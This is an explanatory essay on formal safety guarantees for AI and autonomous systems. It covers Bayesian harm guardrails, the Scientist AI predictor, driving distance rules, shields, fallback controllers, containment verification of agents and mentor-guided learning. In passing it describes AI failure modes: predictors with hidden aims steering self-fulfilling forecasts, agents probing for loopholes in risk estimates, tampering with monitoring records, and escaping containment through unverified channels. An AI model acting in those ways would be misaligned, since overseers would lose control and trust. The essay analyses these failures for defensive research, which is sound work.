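Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, would rather build a "Scientist AI" that only makes predictions than extract a model from an agent with its own goals. Another system could suggest actions, and a program around the predictor would block any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high. Worden objects to neural networks but likes the idea of a model that weighs several hypotheses by their probability.

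Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how cautious such an estimate has to be. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right. A majority could outvote the member with the right theory and approve a disastrous action. Obeying the most worried member would be safe, but that member's theory might fit the evidence very badly. Their solution is to consult the most worried member among those whose theories remain plausible.

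The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to measure how plausible each theory is. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicted the observations. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of harm is the highest estimate given by any theory it keeps.

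Suppose a robot has to cross a frozen pond and starts with three equally likely theories about the ice: it is thick everywhere, it is thin near the reeds, or a warm spring runs beneath it. The robot drills some test holes, and the results are 14 times as probable under the first theory as under the third, and five times as probable under the second as under the third. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 70% for thick ice, 25% for thin ice near the reeds, and 5% for a warm spring.

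| Theory | Probability after drilling | Chance that the ice breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The ice is thick everywhere | 70% | 0.1% |
| The ice is thin near the reeds | 25% | 2% |
| A warm spring runs underneath | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of breaking, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 3.6 percent. A guardrail that accepts risks of up to 5 percent would let the robot cross if it used this average. But with α at 0.04, the spring theory stays in the set, because its probability of 5 percent is more than 4 percent of the total. The estimate of harm is then 60 percent, and the guardrail blocks the crossing. With α at 0.1, the spring theory drops out, the estimate falls to 2 percent, and the guardrail allows the crossing.

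If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action, however long it runs. Each theory about the pond had a prior of one third, so setting α at 0.04 gives slightly less than 88 percent confidence, and 0.1 gives slightly less than 70 percent. For 99 percent confidence, α must be below 1/300. The robot would then have to keep drilling until the results counted against the spring theory about 16 times more heavily.

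The proof relies on a limit to how often evidence is misleading. Observations can temporarily lower the probability of the true theory, but the chance that they ever push it below δ times its prior is at most δ. Otherwise, its probability stays above α, and it passes the guardrail's test because the total it is compared with is never more than 1. Once the true theory is in the set, the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

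This guarantee can hold under distribution shift. A theory may describe how the world changes, such as the spring starting to flow in March, so the observations needn't all come from the same conditions. But one of the theories has to describe the change correctly from the start. The guarantee also becomes harder to use as the list of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories instead of three, 99 percent confidence requires α to be below one in 100 million, and the guardrail has to take into account almost every theory that the data haven't made extremely unlikely.

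Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that exploded if a payout exceeded a certain amount. One of 1,024 possible hidden rules determined the average payouts, and the player had up to 25 pulls. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but rejected almost every lever, so the player won little. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

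Even a guardrail that knew the true rule let many players die when it accepted a 10 percent risk on each pull, because 25 pulls at that risk carry a 93 percent chance of an explosion. The experiment shows that the trade-off between safety and usefulness can be severe, but it is a mild test of the theory because the true rule was always on the list and the computer could calculate the probability of every rule exactly.

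### What the 2026 predictor paper proves

A system that deals with the open world would need far too many theories for that calculation to be feasible. The plan is to train a neural network to approximate the answers, but training could produce a network with aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses that risk.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, including text in which people lie, flatter or pursue their goals. Scientist AI's training data would label such text as something a person said. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website made the claim, and the predictor separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts. Training pushes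 the network towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, and never rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer.

The main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind a guardrail, meaning that their use would raise the probability of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. It sorts predictors by their training loss, a number that measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the network's settings are random. Let *C* be the most that training multiplies that fraction at any level. Then

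probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one random predictor in a trillion were dangerous at every level of loss, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the risk would be at most one in a billion. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but the bound is useful only if *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and give arguments for expecting both to be small.

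Bengio and colleagues' argument about *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If each misjudgement had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, which is doubtful here because a single mistaken belief, such as that distressed users benefit from having their fears confirmed, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. They expect errors that widespread to raise the training loss. However, the bound uses the worst level of loss, so dangerous predictors would also have to be rare among the inaccurate ones.

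The case for a small *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous ones. Training could still favour them by accident if a feature it rewards happened to be common among them. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the theory by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

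The paper is unusually clear about the limits of its theorem. The theorem measures danger by ideal Bayesian probabilities rather than by what is true, and whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". It does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also sets requirements for labelling the data but does not supply a finished method, and it lists testing the central assumptions as future work.

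One of its requirements, which bears directly on distribution shift, is that every cause that operates in the future must already have operated in the past, as the laws of physics have. This allows for new combinations of familiar causes, so a new fluid in a tank needn't be a problem if the predictor has learned enough chemistry. The equivalent is harder to identify for an economy, where people invent new institutions and change their behaviour once they learn how others predict it.

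The design accounts for predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if the predictor publishes a figure of 10 percent, but a 90 percent chance if it publishes 90 percent, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate, so a predictor with hidden aims could steer events by choosing between them. The surrounding program therefore has to choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful outcome.

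### A pessimist with every computable theory

The pond guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose list includes every world model that a computer program could express. The agent ranks these models by probability and selects the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models. When that reward looks much worse than what a human mentor might achieve, the agent tends to let the mentor choose the next action.

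The guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that a program could recognise within a chosen limit on computation, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even think of it. Let *w* be the prior probability of the true world model. The probability that the agent avoids the event, unless the mentor causes it, is at least

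1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

where *c* depends on the event and is smaller for events that the agent's prior makes more far-fetched.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which the agent never receives reward again. Until then, the two worlds produce identical observations, so no evidence can count against the imaginary one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps treating the imaginary world as possible and avoids the event. Arvan used alternatives that no test can rule out as a reason to distrust every test, whereas Cohen and Hutter use them for protection, by building an agent that acts as if they might be true.

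The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is one in a million and *c* is one in a thousand, 99 percent confidence requires the selected models to cover 99.999999999 percent of the total probability. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help, because the observations would raise the probability of the true model before the agent took over. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they don't bound how long this takes.

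No one can run the agent with such a broad list, either. Cohen and Hutter say it is practical only when the list of world models is very simple, and they hope approximations will keep some of its properties. The theorem shows that a guarantee can hold in a world of almost any complexity if computation is unlimited. Engineers building real systems have to shorten the list or approximate the calculation, and either step can invalidate the guarantee.

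### Objections to the Bayesian designs

If engineers shorten the list of theories, the true one may be missing. Bengio and Cohen's 2024 paper has a partial answer. When observations are independent and come from fixed conditions, belief settles on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness is averaged over all observations, so rare harms hardly affect it. Suppose one theory is perfect except that it gives a one-in-a-million accident a one-in-a-billion chance. Another gets the accident right but gives an everyday fifty-fifty event a 51 percent chance. By the usual measure, the first theory is closer to the truth, so a guardrail could settle on it and underestimate the danger.

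A longer list makes this less likely, which is why the 2026 design allows theories in the form of programs of any length. The neural network then has to approximate the result, and it may give wrong answers with high confidence. Bengio and colleagues reply that, with enough training, it should become vanishingly rare for the network to give high confidence where the ideal calculation doesn't. They derive this from the assumption that the network's answers converge on the ideal ones for the kinds of query it receives in use. An agent searching for a plan that the guardrail will accept may produce very different queries. Bengio and colleagues had already listed this as an open problem in 2024, asking how to stop the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

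A system may also learn the wrong idea of harm from its data. It learns about harm from records, and while the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit them equally well. If someone tampers with the records, the second theory starts to fit better. With a small enough α, the 2024 guardrail probably still has both theories in its set at the first attempt to tamper, so it can block the attempt if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

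The system gets that protection by heeding theories that the evidence can't distinguish, but this can also make it useless. For almost any new action, some theory that fits all the data will imply that the action is harmful. Bengio and Cohen's paper suggests that a mentor could show the system which actions are harmless, much as in Cohen and Hutter's design, but it gives no limit on how much good the guardrail might prevent. Blocking an action isn't always safe, either. The 2026 guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. That assumption may be false for a doctor who needs an answer while a patient is deteriorating, and the paper leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

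## Safety limits that need little data and little modelling

A guardrail that predicts the consequences of every action needs a good model of the world, whether people write it or a network learns it. Some engineers instead try to restrict what a system may do until its safety depends on only a few facts, such as how hard a car can brake or which files a program can open. The main controller, which pursues the task, can then be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument doesn't rely on it.

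### A rule for following another car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a safety limit of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They rejected test mileage as evidence because verifying their target of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving after every change to the planning software.

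Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't think a simulator would help, because they concluded that validating one is as hard as validating the driving program. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly, and developers then replace the program. Very occasionally, the new program makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to that manoeuvre, and its accuracy with the old program wouldn't reveal the gap.

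Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense driving rules into mathematics. A car shouldn't hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where it can't see far, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. The guarantee covers only accidents that the car itself causes. A car surrounded by traffic can't stop another driver from hitting it, and it could avoid that risk only by not driving.

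The first rule sets a minimum following distance. In the worst case it allows for, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then responds, but brakes less hard. Let *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's response time, and *a* its greatest acceleration during that time. Let *b*ᵣ be the weakest braking the rear car might then manage, and *b*𝒻 the hardest braking of the front car. The minimum distance is

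*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻²/(2*b*𝒻),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates by at most 3 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4 or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 43 metres.

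While the gap is larger than the minimum, the car may do whatever its planner chooses. Once the gap becomes too small, the car must respond within time ρ and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum is just large enough for this response to prevent a collision, and each new dangerous episode starts from a safe gap, so the argument covers a journey of any length and needs no traffic predictions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that, in the model, a car obeying the rule never hits the car ahead.

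Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions" than as an account of how to drive safely. A regulator can check a car's following distance much more easily than it can check a neural network.

### When the numbers are wrong

The distance rule is itself a small world model, made up of the equations of motion and a few parameters, any of which may be wrong. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 1 metre per second squared, the minimum distance rises from 43 metres to about 217. A car that stayed 43 metres back because its parameters didn't account for the ice would hardly slow down before hitting the stopped car in front at nearly 19 metres per second.

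*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how such errors arise. Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars, supported the work. Worn tyres, wet brakes, a downhill slope or a tight bend can all weaken a car's braking. Measuring the road's average grip isn't enough, because the front car may brake on cleared tyre tracks while the car behind slides on ice slightly to one side. The front car's braking is uncertain too. Most cars can't brake at more than about 10 metres per second squared, but some owners fit better brakes and tyres, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than it could by braking.

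Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula does not cover. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If the rear car can brake harder, the two can collide while both are still moving, even if their calculated stopping points are safely apart. Suppose the rear car in the example brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. The formula then gives a minimum distance of zero, but the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula for such cases.

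Engineers can choose more cautious parameters, but this makes the car less useful. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum following distances from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has far better grip, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car isn't. They doubt that other road users would tolerate gaps of a kilometre on a warm summer day.

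Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and wanted regulators to set the parameters, since the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it changes what the guarantee means. If the front car brakes harder than regulators assumed, the car behind may hit it and injure people without having broken any rule.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the car's operating domain into many smaller ones, such as flat dry roads and icy hills. Engineers would choose parameters for each domain and prove the car safe within it, and the car would switch between domains as conditions changed. On a near-freezing day, for instance, it would assume ice before crossing a bridge, even if it hadn't detected any. The proofs would then be exact, and the uncertainty would be about whether the car had chosen the right domain.

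Making that choice takes perception and forecasting, which usually rely on data. Even the basic rule needs sensors that can measure the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that they could validate their sensing system with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion, partly because at least two independent subsystems would detect each object. The subsystems wouldn't be independent if fog blinded both at once. RSS greatly reduces the need for data about driving decisions but does much less to reduce the need for data about what the car can see.

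### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

Some AI systems learn what to do by trying actions and receiving rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Without a safeguard, such a system may learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a *shield* between the system and its surroundings. The shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions during both training and use.

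One example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of hot water. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The system has to learn to use as little energy as possible, without prior information on how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

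The shield prevents the system from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would add 6 litres, bringing the level to 99. Simple arithmetic gives that limit, but a computer can calculate much more complicated ones by treating the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move that a conservative model allows. The shield permits only actions after which it can still prevent every violation. The game for the tank has 602 states.

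Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if no later actions could then guarantee safety in every environment consistent with the model. A more precise model would therefore let the shield permit more actions.

The shield needs the water level and the limits on the flow, but no information about the heater's energy use or how the system learns. But if someone installs a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102 litres.

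### Taking over while recovery is possible

A fallback controller works in a similar way, but takes over the whole system. In the *simplex architecture*, a complex main controller normally operates the machine, and a decision module hands control to a simpler one when necessary. Engineers certify the decision module and the simple controller in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Sifakis (2026) explains in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a main controller that uses AI needs such support because critical systems must fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, and AI components can't currently guarantee that alone.

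The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can save it. If a car can brake at *b* and is a distance *d* from a wall, its speed must be no more than

√(2*bd*).

A car that is 50 metres from a wall and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less. At 25 metres per second, it would hit the wall at 15, however good its fallback controller was. The decision module therefore has to act while the simple fallback controller can still recover.

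Calculating all the recoverable states in advance is often impractical for complex machines, so engineers can instead have the computer simulate, during operation, what would happen if the fallback controller took over now. The simulation can be short if it ends in a state that is known to be safe, such as a stationary car or an aircraft circling in clear air. Longer simulations are more sensitive to measurement errors.

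Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the software with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The software needed data on where the ground was and how the aircraft could manoeuvre, but it didn't need to predict what the pilot would do.

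*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose fallback controller does not have to be proved safe in advance. The system instead checks the controller's proposed manoeuvres during operation, so the fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although they sometimes issued unsafe commands. Ammann recommends this arrangement as a way to verify a system for a short period at a time.

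Developers can also change the main controller without repeating the safety proof, so an update mostly doesn't restart the count. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. The approach also needs a state that is safe to stay in. A car can usually stop, but a surgeon's robot can't simply stop halfway through an operation, and a software agent can't take back an email it has sent.

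### Proofs about the boundary of a software agent

For a software agent, the equivalent of the distance rule is a limit on which of its requests are carried out. Agents act on the outside world through ordinary software that receives a model's requests and carries them out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving that this software never carries out a forbidden request, whatever the model outputs.

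The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests. Each request must be one of a fixed list of types, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and the verifier checks that the software enforces its policy for every possible request. The proof therefore holds even if the model's requests are mistaken or malicious, and developers can switch to a more capable model without repeating the proof. For the software alone, this is close to Level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where a specification holds in every possible world.

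Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small program for building agents, with four types of request. They proved that it reads files only in a chosen folder, calls only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the verifier took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

The method can cover any property that depends only on the requests, their details and the recorded state of the system. With suitable request types, it could prevent an agent from sending data to an unapproved address, making a forbidden payment, deleting protected files or tampering with the software that monitors it. It does not cover truthfulness or manipulation. A verifier can confirm that a message goes to an approved recipient, but not that the message isn't misleading, because that depends on what it means and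 what the recipient will believe.

The guarantee also depends on how much each approved type of request allows. If one type lets the agent run any command on the computer, a proof that the agent uses only approved types provides almost no protection.

The proof also depends on the agent being able to affect the world only through the verified software. It would be of little use if the agent had another way, like the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend adding a sandbox, which isolates the agent's program from the rest of the computer, but sandboxes have flaws too. They cite a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

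Their experiments also produced a misleading proof. The language models wrote each specification from a template, and the template for one agent had no field for some of the agent's important actions. When given the agent's source code, the models left the nearest field empty. The safety property then required only that every entry in an empty record be permitted, which is always true. The specification passed three quality checks, and the verifier accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another check to catch this.

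### Asking a mentor for help

All these methods require someone to write down the limits in advance. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether a system could learn the limits from a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor, without trying dangerous actions or modelling the world.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that faces a series of situations. In each one, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole series. The agent never learns the probabilities, even afterwards. The difference between its overall chance and the mentor's is called *regret*. As the series grows longer, Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero and the agent to ask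 for help in a shrinking share of situations.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. Throughout each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. Which action is safe varies independently between sections. An agent that asks the mentor for help only 100 times in a million situations will have to guess in at least 99 percent of the sections, and will be wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, although the mentor would always have avoided it.

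Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. The other, *local generalisation*, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in situation *x*′, taking that action in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

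*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

compared with what the mentor would do in *x*. The agent doesn't need to know the constant *L*.

The algorithm maintains a set of guesses about how the mentor chooses, and gives less weight to guesses that turn out wrong. It usually picks a guess at random, favouring those with more weight, and follows it. But it asks the mentor for help at random intervals, and whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. Favouring the more accurate guesses keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

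Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks for help then both approach zero. If *n* numbers describe each of *T* situations, the regret shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the share roughly as *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2). The table gives these factors for a million situations.

| Numbers describing each situation | Factor for the regret | Factor for the share of requests |
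|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

These figures show how slowly the guarantee improves when situations are complicated. If each situation took ten numbers to describe, the first factor wouldn't reach 0.01 until the agent had faced 10⁴² situations. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so any practical use would need a much shorter description of what matters. The figures aren't estimates of the actual risk, because the full bounds also contain constants and logarithms, and the algorithm may do better than its bounds.

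This guarantee handles shifts in the distribution of situations very well. For some classes of mentor, it holds even if an adversary chooses every situation, because the agent asks for help with unfamiliar ones. The theory assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the guarantee handles changes in the correct response less well. If a safe drug becomes contaminated, an AI doctor may keep prescribing it to familiar-looking patients without asking for help.

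Local generalisation can also fail if the agent measures similarity badly. An agent that pays invoices might receive two that differ by one digit in the account number. If it treats them as nearly identical, it could take approval of the first as approval of the second and pay a thief. Plaut and colleagues point out that the assumption needs to hold only for some way of describing situations, and that the algorithm needs only the distances between situations. But someone still has to supply a measure of distance in which dangerous differences are large.

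The mentor must be safe too, because the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor must also answer in time, which the theory assumes will happen. A driverless car about to hit something can't wait for advice, though a doctor often can.

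An agent could satisfy this guarantee without being very useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and which must also earn a high reward. The paper proves that such an agent can do nearly as well on average as the theory's benchmark while asking for help less and less often. The agent still needs a mentor and a way to transfer knowledge between similar situations.

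### What the restrictions gain and lose

Each method replaces a broad claim about the world with narrower ones, which people can often check separately.

| Method | What has to be true | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| RSS distance rule | The braking limits, response time and measured gap are right | Crashes that other drivers cause |
| Shield | The environment stays within the limits of a rough model | Dangers missing from the model or the specification |
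| Fallback controller | The monitor recognises recoverable states, and a safe state exists | Harm that nobody can stop or reverse in time |
| Containment verification | The agent has no other way to act, and the policy forbids the right requests | Harm through permitted requests, including lies |
| Asking for help | The mentor is safe, and advice carries over to similar situations | Mistakes the mentor would make too |

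All of these methods rely on assumptions about the world and can fail under distribution shift. In the first four, however, the assumptions are about things that don't depend on the AI, so the safety argument can survive changes to the AI that would invalidate a record of its past behaviour. For example, a new version of a driving program doesn't change how hard the car can brake, and a more persuasive language model doesn't change which folder the verified software can read. Engineers can also monitor a few physical limits much more easily than every assumption in a large world model.

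These limits still need some data. If engineers knew the hardest braking on the road only from observation, the 3/*n* rule would apply to their limit too. Physics helps set the limit, but Koopman and colleagues note that some tyre materials grip better than the usual textbook limit allows, so a rigorous proof would also have to restrict which tyres people fit.

The loss of scope matters more for general-purpose AI. These methods work best when people can define the harm as crossing a measurable limit, such as a distance, a water level or a list of approved accounts. They don't help much with Worden's example of a chatbot whose replies do harm through what people think of them, unless a mentor can judge the replies or the designers drastically limit what the chatbot may write.

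A limit also can't make a system useful. Sifakis distinguishes goals that a system must always respect, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it must reach, such as a destination. He notes that a system can respect the first kind without making progress towards the second. A developer therefore has to choose limits that still let the system do its task. This is easy for the water tank, which can work normally between 4 and 93 litres, but hard for an assistant whose users expect it to write to anyone on any subject.

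Limits on individual systems may not limit their combined effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that a car can calculate a safe response to each nearby vehicle separately, then obey the strictest one. They also proved that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the rules and assumptions. Limits on individual software agents don't automatically prevent collective harm in this way. If a company allows each of 10,000 agents to spend $1,000 a day, a shared mistake could cost it $10 million in a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

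## How learned models perform outside their training data

Fixed limits work when people can define a harm in advance in measurable terms. For other harms, supporters of learned models want a system to predict the consequences of its own actions. When conditions change, this approach is safe only if the model stays accurate or at least signals that its predictions have become unreliable, so that a simpler controller can take over. The most thorough tests come from weather forecasting, where researchers can remove one kind of storm from the training data and compare a learned model's forecasts with those computed from the laws of physics.

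### Accurate orbits from the wrong law of gravity

A model can predict very well without having learned the rule that produces its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

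The team then trained the same network a little further, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. A network that had learned the law from the orbits should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the force poorly. For each of five samples of solar systems, the team used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, the force depended only on a single mass and not on distance. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

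An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in a game, then trained one further to reconstruct the board. It often produced the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the network had learned just enough about the board to do that.

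The experiment shows that a high score on one question is weak evidence of how the model will answer another. It doesn't show that predictions of position fail under distribution shift, because the test orbits came from the same simulator as the training orbits. More data may not fix the model's failure, since the training set already contained 20 billion tokens, the small units of data that a transformer processes. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbital data, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

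Models that generate video of traffic have made more visible mistakes. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects examples in which a learned model placed cars off the road or made parked cars vanish from one frame to the next. A planner that relied on a model with the second fault could steer into a space where a car was still parked. Those systems are now old, and newer ones may do better.

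### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created a distribution shift. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. It was trained on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2015.

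The team measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained five versions on each dataset, each starting from different random settings.

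They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The models trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The models trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

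Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, shows how this could mislead a forecaster. The team made 255 forecasts with each group of models by starting each of the group's five versions from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather. Almost all the forecasts from the models trained on strong storms reached Category 5. In every forecast from the models trained without them, Lee weakened at first and its central pressure then stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. A forecaster relying on those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

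Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem either. The three groups of models were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker hurricanes, and even on the paths of the strongest ones.

The models did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models still predicted that Category 5 storms in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, a model trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as one trained on the full dataset. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, which all the training sets included, didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes draw theirs from condensing water vapour.

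A learned model may therefore predict an event that is new to a region if the same physical process has produced similar events elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a possible example, the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. The rain was unprecedented there, but the learned model GraphCast predicted it well.

Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of event. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn similarly, but they call the wider implications speculative. They also cite evidence that AI weather models keep much of their short-term skill in a changed climate, so a shift in average conditions may reduce forecast accuracy less than a storm of unprecedented strength would.

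### Record heat, cold and wind

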